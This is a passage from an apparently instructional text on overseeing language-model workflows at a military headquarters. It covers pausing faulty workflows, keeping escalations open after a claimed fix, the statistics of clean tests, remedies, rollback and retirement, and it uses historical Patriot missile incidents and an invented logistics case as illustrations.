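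For other faults, the right limit depends on the task. A 10% error rate may be tolerable in a tool that drafts reports on a training exercise, because the officer who edits the draft was at the exercise and will probably notice a mistake. A 1% rate may be far too high for fuel figures that a convoy depends on tonight. TM-50H justifies its 10% limit by arguing that decisions based on invented content do more harm than a suspension. That is often true, but not if the manual process makes more mistakes than the tool or takes longer than the commander can wait.

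A fixed limit still has an advantage, since an owner under pressure cannot argue it away. A headquarters could keep 10% as the maximum for every workflow and have each functional owner set a lower limit for their task before release. The owner would need to consider what happens if someone acts on a wrong output, how likely the reader is to notice the error, and how good the manual alternative is.

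### An incomplete restriction: Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces restricted the Patriot system after a fatal error but kept using it, and it caused another death. Patriot is a weapon system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, so it is outside the definition of decision support, but people can make the same mistake when they restrict a workflow.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

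At 02:48 Kuwait time on 23 March (23:48 GMT on 22 March), a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's identification equipment did not respond, probably because of a power failure. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

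US Central Command later concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Retraining or replacing that crew would therefore not have fixed the main problem.

On 25 March, as Fox News reported, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to it. The attack damaged the radar. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence secretary, explained in a report summary (2005) that the aircraft fired because the battery was believed to be an enemy one.

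*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units restricted the system after the Tornado incident. They put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. It could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, which apparently gave commanders time for a second look. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's response to the losses.

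On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

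The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that Central Command had concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's account differs slightly, in that the operators were reacting to a missile that did not exist. Only Hawley describes the standby arrangement, and his essay is an expert's recollection, not an official inquiry. His description does fit the Defense Science Board's finding that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software.

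The restriction depended on everyone remembering that "ready" now meant "fire". A workflow can have the same weakness. Suppose an engineer blocks the release of readiness summaries but lets the workflow keep writing them. Three days later, a colleague turns release back on to test one summary, and the system sends out all 120 waiting summaries. Before relying on a restriction, the technical owner should list every action that could undo the restriction and check whether someone might take any of those actions for an ordinary reason.

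After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to get such approval before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order was close to a complete pause. No more missiles came, and the order caused no visible harm. This was partly luck, and it does not show that the same decision would be right in another war.

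The Patriot losses also show how much an error rate depends on the denominator. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, a rate of 0.005% per flight. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. The rate per flight might look acceptable even though three people died.

### The invented case: the pause calculation

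At 08:15 on 14 March, 20 minutes after the analyst's report, the head of the logistics section quarantines all 40 of that morning's summaries. Nobody knows the cause yet, so he cannot tell which summaries are safe. He tells planners to call his section if they need a vehicle figure. Nine units have moves planned that day, so his staff count those units' records by hand, which takes four and a half staff hours.

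After finding the cause that afternoon, the engineer searches the database copies for runs with a missing code. By 17:30 he has listed 18, including the 4 that had gone to planners uncorrected.

One of the 4 had already affected a decision. A planner had assigned Unit 31 a supply run on 16 March that needed 30 trucks, because the unit's summary showed 34 available. The unit had only 26, so he moved part of the load to another unit, which took him an hour. Without the look-back, he might not have learned of the shortage until the trucks were due to leave.

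The head of the section has to decide whether to pause the workflow before the 05:30 run. Over nine days, 4 of the 360 summaries (1.1%) were wrong and reached planners. Writing the summaries manually would take 20 staff hours a day, and it would let fewer errors through only if less than 1.1% of the manual summaries were wrong after review.

He does not know the manual error rate. Summaries from before the workflow could help, but he would have to check about 270 and find no errors to be reasonably confident that the manual rate is below 1.1%. The workflow's own rate is also uncertain and, with only 4 errors to go on, could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.8%.

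Suppose 0.5% of manual summaries, or 0.2 a day, would be wrong. A complete pause would then prevent about 0.24 errors a day and require 20 staff hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm one error does. The middle columns give that harm in staff hours, using invented figures.

| Use of the summaries | Harm from one error | Harm prevented a day | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning briefing | 1 hour | 0.24 hours | Keep running, with a warning |
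| Weekly repair plan | 20 hours | 5 hours | Keep running, with extra review |
| Orders for tonight's moves | 200 hours | 49 hours | Pause |

The break-even point is about 82 staff hours of harm per error. Staff hours are a poor measure when an error could get someone hurt, so the commander then has to judge the risk directly. The calculation still helps to show how many staff hours it would take to reduce that risk.

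But if 2% of manual summaries are wrong, manual work would let through 0.8 errors a day, nearly twice as many as the workflow. The more serious the consequences of an error, the worse pausing would be, because planners would receive more wrong figures.

Now that the owners know the cause, they can pause only the affected summaries, which are those for units with missing codes. There have been about two a day, and writing them by hand takes one staff hour instead of 20. This would not be enough if the engineer has misunderstood the cause, so reviewers will also count the key records for every unit that is about to move.

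The engineer looks for ways around the restriction and finds that planners can start a run themselves at any hour, including before the codes arrive. He blocks this and sets the held summaries to stay held even if someone restarts the workflow. The head of the section approves the arrangement at 18:00.

The data and AI office, however, suspends the 04:00 fuel workflow for the night, because its owner has not finished his look-back and cannot tell how many wrong summaries have reached users. Writing all 60 summaries by hand would take 30 staff hours, so the office has the units that will move the next day phone in their fuel needs instead. It lets the convoy workflow run, because its records and codes arrive together, and asks the planners to confirm each unit's code on that evening's list, which takes ten minutes.

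On the morning of 15 March, three codes are late. Staff spend 90 minutes writing those three readiness summaries by hand, and the other 37 go through review as usual.

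## Why a claimed fix does not end the escalation

In the invented case, the fuel workflow stayed off on the night of 14 March. Its engineer was off duty when the data and AI office phoned the workflow's functional owner, and nobody had told the engineer about the missing unit codes. On the morning of 15 March he read the notes on the three rejected summaries, each of which listed vehicles the unit did not own. He concluded that the model was inventing vehicles and added a line to the prompt: "List only vehicles that appear in the records." At 10:00 he ran the workflow for five units, and all five summaries were correct. He then wrote to the office that the fault was fixed and asked it to close the escalation.

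The office should keep the escalation open even though the engineer is honest and did run the tests. This means a named person there follows the fault until the owners have dealt with its effects and someone other than the engineer has confirmed the repair.

### What a repair leaves unsettled

**The cause may remain after the symptom has gone.** The Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a guidance handbook for developers of military equipment, says that a correction rarely removes a type of failure completely. Engineers express its effect as a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which the failure rate drops. With a factor of 0.70, 30% of the failures remain. If the fuel workflow writes 60 summaries a day and had a 5% error rate before the fix, about six summaries a week would still be wrong. The 0.70 is only an example and was not derived from language-model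 workflows. The handbook also cautions that interim corrections may only appear to work in testing, so the final version needs its own test. A ten-minute prompt edit made to get through the night is an interim correction of this kind.

**Other systems may share the fault.** The engineer's new prompt does not change the readiness and convoy workflows, which use the same name-matching step. If he had changed that step instead, he might have altered all three workflows, and the owners of the other two would not have known why their output was different.

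**Earlier outputs may still be in use.** Repairing a workflow does not correct the summaries it has already sent. USAREUR-AF's *Post-Test* (2026), a draft exam for engineers on the TM-40H course, includes a question about a workflow whose output is wrong. The correct answer is to return to the previous version, notify the affected users, and investigate the root cause before redeploying. An engineer who has only changed the workflow still has to make sure somebody warns the users.

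**The person who made the repair should not be its only judge.** An engineer who thinks the model reports vehicles that aren't there will naturally test for that error. If his explanation is wrong, his tests are likely to miss the fault for the same reason his repair did. Someone else should choose the test cases, preferably from the original bad inputs and without asking the engineer which ones he expects to pass.

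DOT&E's *Reliability Growth*, an example plan from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, shows how a large programme might arrange this. A board of government and contractor staff meets monthly to review the root cause, the proposed correction and the method for verifying it. The developer, a user representative and an independent evaluator all vote on how to score failures, but the evaluator's vote decides the final assessment. Staff keep monitoring a correction after verifying it. A headquarters with three engineers can't run such a board, but two of them can check each other's repairs.

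Repairing faults without reporting them hides patterns of failure. Suppose a search tool shared by several workflows causes ten faults in three months, and engineers patch eight of them within a day. If they report only the two they could not patch, the central governance authority will think the tool fails a fifth as often as it does, and may approve it for another workflow. The monthly review figures would not correct this, because a patch that hides the symptom also lowers the number of rejected summaries.

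### What five clean tests are worth

Suppose the engineer's edit did nothing and 5% of the fuel summaries are still wrong. Each randomly chosen test would then have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all five of his tests pass would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

The same reasoning gives the highest error rate that a set of clean tests leaves plausible. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

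*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five tests the limit is 45%, because a workflow that gets 45% of its summaries wrong would still pass all five about one time in 20. For larger sets, 3 divided by the number of tests gives almost the same answer as the formula.

| Clean tests, no failures | Chance of this result if 5% of summaries are still wrong | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
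| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |
| 149 | 0.05% | 2% |

Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 2% takes 149 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the total needed rises to 236. These figures assume that the tests are independent and represent the inputs the workflow receives in service.

They also assume that the engineer chooses the number of tests in advance and counts all of them. If a set of five fails, he may reword the prompt and try another five. Even if neither version of the prompt has any effect, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the two sets will pass. A report of "five out of five" should therefore mention any earlier sets that failed.

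USAREUR-AF's TM-40H requires engineers to rerun the full test suite after any change to the prompt. If a test that used to pass now fails, the failure blocks the new version until someone investigates. This is a good rule, but the suite may contain as few as five cases. The answer key to the USAREUR-AF exam calls for more than 100, but those cases check that the output has a consistent format, so a summary that had the right headings but listed another unit's vehicles would pass all of them.

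The code that decides what counts as a pass is also worth reading. The sample code in TM-40H compares the readiness percentage in the summary with the source records and accepts a difference of up to two points. If the code cannot find a percentage, it marks the check as "skipped", and the suite counts the case as passed unless another check failed. A prompt edit that made the model leave out the percentage could therefore turn a failed test into a pass.

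### Testing the condition that caused the fault

Random tests are inefficient when a fault appears only under particular conditions. In the invented case, a unit's code is missing in about 5% of runs, and the workflow picks the wrong unit in every one of those runs. An inspector who tests at random would need 20 runs on average to see one. If the inspector removes a unit's code on purpose, the first run shows whether the repair did anything.

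Targeted tests also support a stronger claim when they pass. Twenty clean runs with different missing codes give an upper limit of 14% on the error rate when a code is missing. Since codes are missing in 5% of all runs, the limit on errors from this cause is 5% of 14%, or 0.7% of all summaries. It would take about 430 clean random tests to reach the same limit.

The calculation holds only if codes go missing no more often than before, and it covers only this one cause. The repair could also have broken something else, so the tester needs a set of ordinary cases as well. For example, a new rule that stops the system from writing a summary without a code might also reject valid codes that contain a space.

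A targeted test has to go through the part of the workflow that failed. One of the tests in TM-40H checks whether the output keeps to the requested unit when the records have similar unit identifiers. But the tester supplies the records, so the test covers the model and not the step that selects its records. The fuel workflow could pass this test every day and still summarise the wrong unit because that step selected the wrong records.

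For a fault in ordinary code, a single targeted test can be almost conclusive. If a workflow used to stop at 50 records, one run for a unit with 120 vehicles shows whether it now retrieves all their records. Repeating a test matters mainly for the model, because its answers vary between runs.

### When a hundred tests count as ten

Tests are independent if, once you know the overall error rate, the result of one doesn't help you predict the result of another. Many sets of tests are not independent. Suppose the engineer takes the records of ten units and runs each unit's records ten times. He has 100 results, but if the outcome depends on the records, the nine repeats for each unit add almost no information.

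Survey statisticians have a formula that gives a rough idea of the loss. If the tests come in groups of *m*, and *r* measures how alike the results in a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), then *n* tests are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. The table applies this to the engineer's 100 runs.

| Similarity within a group (*r*) | Equivalent independent tests | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
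|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

If every test passes, the tester cannot estimate *r* from the results and has to judge it from how the workflow works. The missing codes depend more on the night than on the unit, because one slow database load can delay several codes at once. Sixty clean summaries from a night when the load was on time are therefore weak evidence about the next slow night. It is better to test a few units on each of ten nights than every unit on one night.

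The checker can also make test results depend on each other. If the language model that wrote the summaries also grades them, it may fail to flag the mistakes it tends to make. All the results could then be wrong in the same direction, and running more tests would not help.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. Engineers had released corrected software nine days earlier, but it had not yet reached the battery.

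GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the system kept time. When the radar detects an object that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only signals from that area, called the range gate. If the object is there, the system confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. If the time is wrong, the range gate is in the wrong place and the radar misses the object.

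The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. A binary computer cannot store one tenth exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal. The stored value was too small by about one part in a million, so the error in the calculated time grew with every hour since the last restart.

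| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After Patriot had run continuously for about 20 hours, the target was outside the range gate. Patriot's designers had not expected anyone to run it for that long. They built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and they expected crews to move it after a few hours. In the Gulf, the system stayed in fixed positions and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5.

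An earlier improvement had probably made the fault dangerous. In the 1992 article *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Skeel explained that the inaccurate clock alone should have done little harm. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both pulse times are short by nearly the same amount, the errors cancel. But during the Gulf deployment, programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to only some of the about half a dozen places in the program that needed it. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer cancelled. Skeel does not identify his source for this, and GAO does not mention it, but it explains why such a small clock error mattered.

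The first sign of trouble came from Israeli commanders, who used portable data recorders on their systems. US commanders had recorders too but did not use them because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. The Israeli data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February and showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Officials there thought Israel's experience was unusual and assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

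They did not calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless, although they had the data to do so. The shift grows in proportion to running time, and Patriot cannot track a Scud once the shift reaches 50%. If the shift is 20% after 8 hours, it reaches 50% after 20 hours.

On 21 February the office told Patriot users that very long run times could shift the range gate, and that a software change was on its way. It did not say how many hours counted as "very long". Officials later told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken a crew at most four and a half minutes a day and kept the shift to about 55 metres, but crews could not have known from the message how often to restart.

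The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The corrected software reached the base the next day. Army officials attributed the delay to the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that relies on earlier accounts, reports that the software left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh on 24 February, but did not have the highest delivery priority. If those dates are right, the correction was already in Saudi Arabia the day before the attack.

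The new software might not have saved the 28 soldiers, because a battery that tracked the Scud correctly could still have missed it. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed target in only about 9% of the cases in which Patriot fired, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The Army had collected too little data to determine how many of the rest succeeded.

Patriot ran conventional software in a weapon system, so the comparison with a language-model workflow has limits. The clock error followed an exact formula, and anyone with the Israeli data could have predicted when the system would fail. A language model's mistakes are much less predictable. Staff also usually have time to check a wrong readiness figure by phone, while a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile has no time for such a check.

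The Dhahran case still shows that people can depend on an old version after a fault has been fixed in the new one. On 16 February the project office had a correction, but the battery at Dhahran did not have it. The same can happen within one headquarters if an engineer corrects a workflow but the nightly schedule still starts the previous version, or if another section runs a copy it made last month. Anyone who reports a fault as fixed should therefore specify which version contains the repair and where that version is running.

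A warning that "Some summaries may be unreliable" is similarly vague, because it doesn't tell a planner what to do. He could follow a specific limit, such as "Count the vehicles yourself before you use any summary written before 06:00." The person who writes the warning should also check how people use the system. The project office assumed that its users ran Patriot for short periods, and it could have checked by calling each battalion.

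After the war, both the Army and GAO checked the repair in ways that a headquarters could copy. The Army ran an endurance test to see whether long running times caused other problems. GAO's staff examined the program's code to confirm the Army's explanation and repeated the key calculations behind the correction.

### The case for closing early

Reporting continues after a claimed repair because a few clean tests are weak evidence that the repair worked. Staff may feel that this wastes their time, since most repairs probably do work. Suppose that 80% of past repairs succeeded completely and the rest left a 5% error rate unchanged. Before any tests, that record alone puts the chance that a new repair has failed at 20%. Five clean random tests reduce it only to 16%, because failed repairs usually pass them too. After 59 clean tests, it is about 1%.

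Some faults are too small to follow up. If a template has a misspelt heading, the engineer can see the cause, correct it and check the page. Such a fault belongs in the weekly list. The rule against closing an escalation because someone claims a fix applies only to faults that met an escalation trigger. If one of those turns out to be trivial, the authority can close it with a one-line reply.

Urgent operations are a harder case. A commander who needs fuel figures in an hour cannot wait for 149 tests, and a repair that probably works may be better than no figures at all. Corrections can also interrupt operations. Each of the six software changes to Patriot during the war took a battery out of action for at least an hour or two, while Scuds could arrive at any time. But urgency is easy to overuse as an argument. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) found that a perceived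 urgency to deploy new technology often puts defence systems into service before anyone has shown that they are reliable enough.

A workflow can run while an escalation is still open. Someone can decide separately whether to run it, based on the evidence available at the time. If the commander accepts the risk of an untested repair for one night, the summaries can go out while the authority keeps checking other workflows and earlier outputs.

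The rule is most likely to fail in practice because of reporting fatigue. If owners have to write a page every day about a fault they consider solved, some will start to call faults solved so that they can stop writing, and others will not report the next one. For example, if a headquarters has 12 escalated faults in a week and each needs a progress report that takes half an hour to write, the reports will take six hours of staff time, mostly from the people doing the repairs. Three-minute notices would take 36 minutes in total.

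### A short notice that keeps the escalation open

When someone believes that a fault is fixed, a notice of seven lines is enough:

- the fault, with the number of one bad output
- what changed, in which version, and where that version is running
- how many tests passed and failed, including earlier attempts
- whether those tests included the condition that caused the fault
- which other workflows might share the fault
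- who is checking earlier outputs
- who will verify the repair, and by when

The engineer may answer "unknown" on any line. That answer shows the authority where to help, and he loses nothing by admitting it. He should not have to attach test files or explain the cause at length, since the person who verifies the repair can ask for either.

Sending the notice changes the status of the escalation from "open" to "repair claimed". The engineer can then go back to other work, and nobody should ask him for further updates unless a check fails. Only the authority can change the status to "closed", and only after it has the results of the independent test and the search through earlier outputs. If the repair was simple and nobody used a bad output, closing the escalation may take only an hour.

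The authority should also acknowledge the notice the same day and name the person following it. If staff send notices for months and never hear back, they will reasonably conclude that nobody reads them. Telling the engineer when his notice led to a discovery in another workflow also helps, because otherwise he sees only the effort of reporting.

### The invented case: tests that could not fail

The duty officer at the data and AI office keeps the escalation open when he receives the fuel engineer's message on 15 March. He sends the engineer the seven lines to fill in and receives the reply at 10:40.

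| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault | Fuel summaries list vehicles that the unit does not own, for example FS-0312-07 |
| Change | One new line in the prompt, version 2.5, not yet on the nightly schedule |
| Tests | Five runs at 10:00, all correct, no earlier attempts |
| Was the failing condition present? | Unknown |
| Other workflows | Unknown |
| Earlier outputs | Functional owner is searching, not finished |
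| Verification | Nobody yet |

The duty officer knows about the late codes, so the fourth line makes him suspicious. He tells the engineer about them and asks the readiness workflow's engineer, who had no part in the repair, to choose a new test. The readiness engineer restores an isolated copy of the database to its state at 04:00 on 12 March, when three units had no code, and runs the fuel workflow on it with the new prompt.

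All three summaries describe the wrong unit. The model followed its new instruction to list only vehicles that appear in the records, but the records belong to other units. Every code had arrived by 10:00 on 15 March, so none of the fuel engineer's five tests could have exposed the fault. The chance of a clean result was therefore 100%, not 77%.

At 14:00 the functional owner finishes his search and finds that a code was missing for 27 of the 540 fuel summaries (5%). All 27 describe the wrong unit. Reviewers had rejected only three of them, because units with similar names often have similar vehicles. Planners had used two of the other 24 to decide how much fuel to deliver on 16 March. The owner phones both units for the correct figures, and the planners change the orders that afternoon.

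## Restoring, restricting or retiring the system

The fuel engineer's new prompt line failed because the fault was in the step that selects records, which runs before the model receives any text. Once the owners know the cause, they can choose a remedy that addresses it. If no remedy does, the headquarters can limit what people use the system for, or withdraw it.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

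| Remedy | Cause it can address | Possible side effect | Fresh approval from the central authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data correction | Wrong, missing or late records | Output changes in every workflow that reads the same records | For a new data source |
| Prompt or rule change | The model omits or misreads records it did receive | Parts of the summary that were right may change too | For a new prompt structure or output format |
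| Software repair | Faults in retrieval, matching, calculation or formatting | The new code may reject valid inputs | If other workflows share the code |
| Model replacement | Errors specific to one model, or the loss of its supplier | Prompts written for the old model may work less well | Always |
| Retraining | The model handles a whole class of inputs badly | The model may lose abilities it had before | Always |
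| User training | Misuse, or errors that reviewers could have noticed | Staff may rely on it in place of a repair | No |
| Narrower permitted use | A fault that matters only for some tasks or conditions | Users may find ways around the limit | To widen the use again |

The approvals in the last column are suggestions. They are partly based on the version numbering in USAREUR-AF's TM-40H, which gives a new major number to changes in prompt structure, output format or data sources, and a new minor number to small changes in wording or settings. A small change can still do a lot of damage, so any repair for an escalated fault should also go to the authority for approval.

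The Pentagon's *RAI Toolkit* quotes a stricter rule for autonomous weapons, which need a new senior review when their algorithms, missions or operating environment change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. For other systems, it asks teams whether they have a plan to update their assessments after such changes.

A better model cannot make up for missing information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. American doctrine does not require target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, and it is unclear whether anyone did it in this case. If the note never reached the people or software choosing targets, the remedy would be to correct the data and require the check.

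Retraining adjusts the model itself with new examples. A model can lose an old ability while it learns a new one, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update. A headquarters that buys its model as a service usually cannot retrain it and has to ask the supplier to do it.

American headquarters may have to replace a model even when nothing is wrong with it. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the adoption of leading models within 30 days of release, but the department has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match. This need not mean that every workflow switches at once. But if a headquarters did switch 30 workflows, and each took an engineer one day to test, one engineer would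 need 30 working days, and a 30-day period has only about 21 or 22. Two engineers could finish in 15 working days, which would leave about six to repair whatever the tests exposed.

User training works best for misuse and is a weak remedy for errors that are hard to see. In the invented case, reviewers rejected only 3 of the 27 fuel summaries that described the wrong unit. Even if training had tripled that number, 18 would have got past them.

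Restricting a system's use makes sense if the fault occurs mainly in certain conditions. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures concern image recognition and may be out of date. A headquarters using such a tool could have analysts examine the images themselves in bad weather. Restrictions can also depend on who receives the output. TM-40H allows internal equipment summaries with standard coordination but requires command approval for automated readiness reports that leave the formation. A headquarters could keep using a workflow with a doubtful record internally but stop sending its reports outside the formation.

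Often the best choice is to combine a remedy that removes the root cause with one that catches the same bad output if it returns for a different reason, as NORAD's new message checks did.

### Returning a workflow to service

1. The technical owner documents the cause, or records that it is unknown.
2. Someone who did not make the repair tests it, including under the condition that caused the fault.
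3. The technical owner reruns the old tests, to see whether the repair broke anything else.
4. The workflow runs once on current data, and a reviewer checks the output before anyone uses it.
5. The functional owner accepts the remaining risk in writing.
6. The central governance authority approves the restart, with or without conditions.
7. The functional owner tells users what changed and what is still off limits.
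8. Staff check more of the output than usual for a fixed period.

The tests come before the functional owner signs, because the owner cannot sensibly accept a risk that nobody has estimated. Under TM-40H, C2DAO approves a new workflow before its trial run. It is better to approve a restart after the trial, when the authority has more evidence.

A single trial run is weak evidence about the error rate, but it can expose set-up faults that tests on an isolated copy would miss, such as a wrong data path, a missing permission or an outdated model service. For the same reason, under the manual, engineers should move the tested version into service instead of rebuilding it there. They should also schedule each run after the source data have updated. In the invented case, the trial run would have exposed the late unit codes if the engineer had repeated it after the database change.

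The functional owner can restart a low-risk workflow even if the cause is unknown, provided there is an added safeguard, such as a separate calculation of every readiness rate. A workflow that supports tonight's movement orders should stay paused. The owner can compare the remaining risk with the risk of doing the work manually, as when deciding whether to pause. JSP 936 similarly allows the argument, when AI replaces human decision-making, that the AI adds no more risk than the people did.

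The approval step needs qualified people. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised positions as of February 2026. An office that small could not examine every restart across the department, so each headquarters needs its own qualified reviewer. If nobody answers a request in time, the workflow should stay restricted and the commander can decide, because automatic approval would let the most restarts through at the offices with the fewest staff to check them.

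How long the extra checks should last depends on how often the condition that caused the fault occurs. Two weeks of checks are plenty for a condition that occurs five times a day but almost useless for one that occurs once a month. If the condition is rare, staff should create it in an isolated copy of the system. The checks also need an end date, because reviewers who expect to count records indefinitely will probably start to skip some.

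Routine alert limits may also be too loose just after a repair. TM-40H calls for an alert if the number of source records falls below 20% of normal or rises above 200%. A unit could lose half its records without triggering an alert. A headquarters could set the limits at 90% and 110% for the first few weeks and accept some false alarms.

### Why a rollback needs a trial

An older version of a workflow was good enough for the data at the time, but since then the database team may have renamed a field, a new type of vehicle may have arrived, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model that version used. For example, the database might start using a new code, which the current version recognises, for vehicles that can drive but not tow. The old version would ignore those vehicles and report a readiness rate that looks normal.

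A rollback can also restore a fault that engineers repaired after the old version last ran. The technical owner should therefore list every change made since then and test those that could affect the old version. JSP 936 similarly requires the team to show that the AI still performs satisfactorily after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system.

Performance can fall sharply when the data change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that recognised targets well under perfect conditions but did badly after a subtle change. Military Times puts its accuracy in real conditions at about 25%, while its confidence rating was 90%. The 2021 test did not involve a rollback, but an old version running on new data faces the same problem, and its confidence rating may give no warning.

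The rollback instructions in TM-40H require a trial but cite the wrong steps for it, because the document's step numbers have shifted. They refer engineers to steps 6 and 7 of the deployment procedure, which now cover the model service and account access. The trial is in steps 9 and 10, so an engineer who followed the reference as written would skip it.

### Grounds for retirement

A workflow that keeps failing for different reasons may have a poor design that no single repair will correct. The headquarters could set a limit on failures in advance, such as three escalated faults in six months or the return of the same fault after two repairs.

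If investigators cannot find out why a system gave a false casualty estimate, nobody can predict when it will do so again. According to JSP 936, some applications are too risky for AI because nobody can gather enough evidence that it is dependable, and defence organisations must not adopt it for them. The same reasoning applies to a system already in use if it has an unexplained fault that could do serious harm.

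If the supplier stops supporting the model, the headquarters may be unable to fix security flaws, get old logs or find out what changed in the model. A workflow can continue on an unmaintained model for a while, but the risk grows.

Review can take so long that AI summaries save no staff time. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each summary, the readiness workflow saves only 10 of the 20 staff hours that manual summaries take. At 30 minutes each, it saves nothing, and the headquarters still has to maintain the workflow.

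The *RAI Toolkit* advises teams to set conditions under which a system retires automatically. This helps because an engineer who has spent a year on a workflow can nearly always think of another repair to try. But an automatic switch-off could come in the middle of an operation. A reasonable compromise is to have someone outside the team decide within a week of the condition being met, with retirement as the default.

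Retiring a system is easier if another method still exists. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Each replacement may simplify the work, but it also removes a fallback. A headquarters should keep the old tool, or a practised manual process, until the new one has worked through at least one busy period.

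### Withdrawing a workflow

TM-40H has a procedure for retiring workflows that are no longer needed or have been replaced by a newer one. The engineer marks the workflow as deprecated, notifies the known users of its output and sets an end date, giving at least 30 days' notice except in an emergency. On that date the engineer turns off the schedule, then keeps the configuration and outputs for 90 days, updates the register and notifies C2DAO.

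A workflow that has failed needs a different order:

1. Stop the unsafe part immediately, and tell the central governance authority.
2. Find everyone who uses the output, including other workflows that read it and sections that have made their own copy.
3. Choose a replacement, and have staff practise with it.
4. Set an end date for any part that is still safe to use, and announce it.
5. On that date, turn off the schedule, block runs that users start themselves, and remove the workflow's access to data.
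6. Keep the evidence, update the register and confirm that no copy is still running.

Thirty days' notice is reasonable for a harmless workflow whose users have to rearrange their work, but a dangerous workflow should never be kept running to complete a notice period. Thirty days may also be too short for a model that many workflows depend on.

Ninety days is probably too short a time to keep evidence after a serious incident. GAO reported on the false missile warnings of June 1980 in 1981, and on the February 1991 failure at Dhahran in 1992. The British report on the Tornado shot down in March 2003 appeared in 2004. Each report appeared at least six months after the event. The investigators collected much of their evidence earlier, but others may need to check it later, and some harm is discovered only months afterward.

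Under the manual's retention rule, the engineer keeps the configuration and the outputs, but the sample monitoring log deliberately leaves out the text of prompts and outputs. After 90 days, an investigator might find only run times and pass rates. A headquarters could keep records for 90 days for workflows with no serious incidents, and keep all other records for at least two years, or until any investigation or legal case has ended. Longer storage gives an intruder more to steal, so the files belong in a protected archive. A legal adviser should check whether records law requires a longer period.

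### Documented withdrawals

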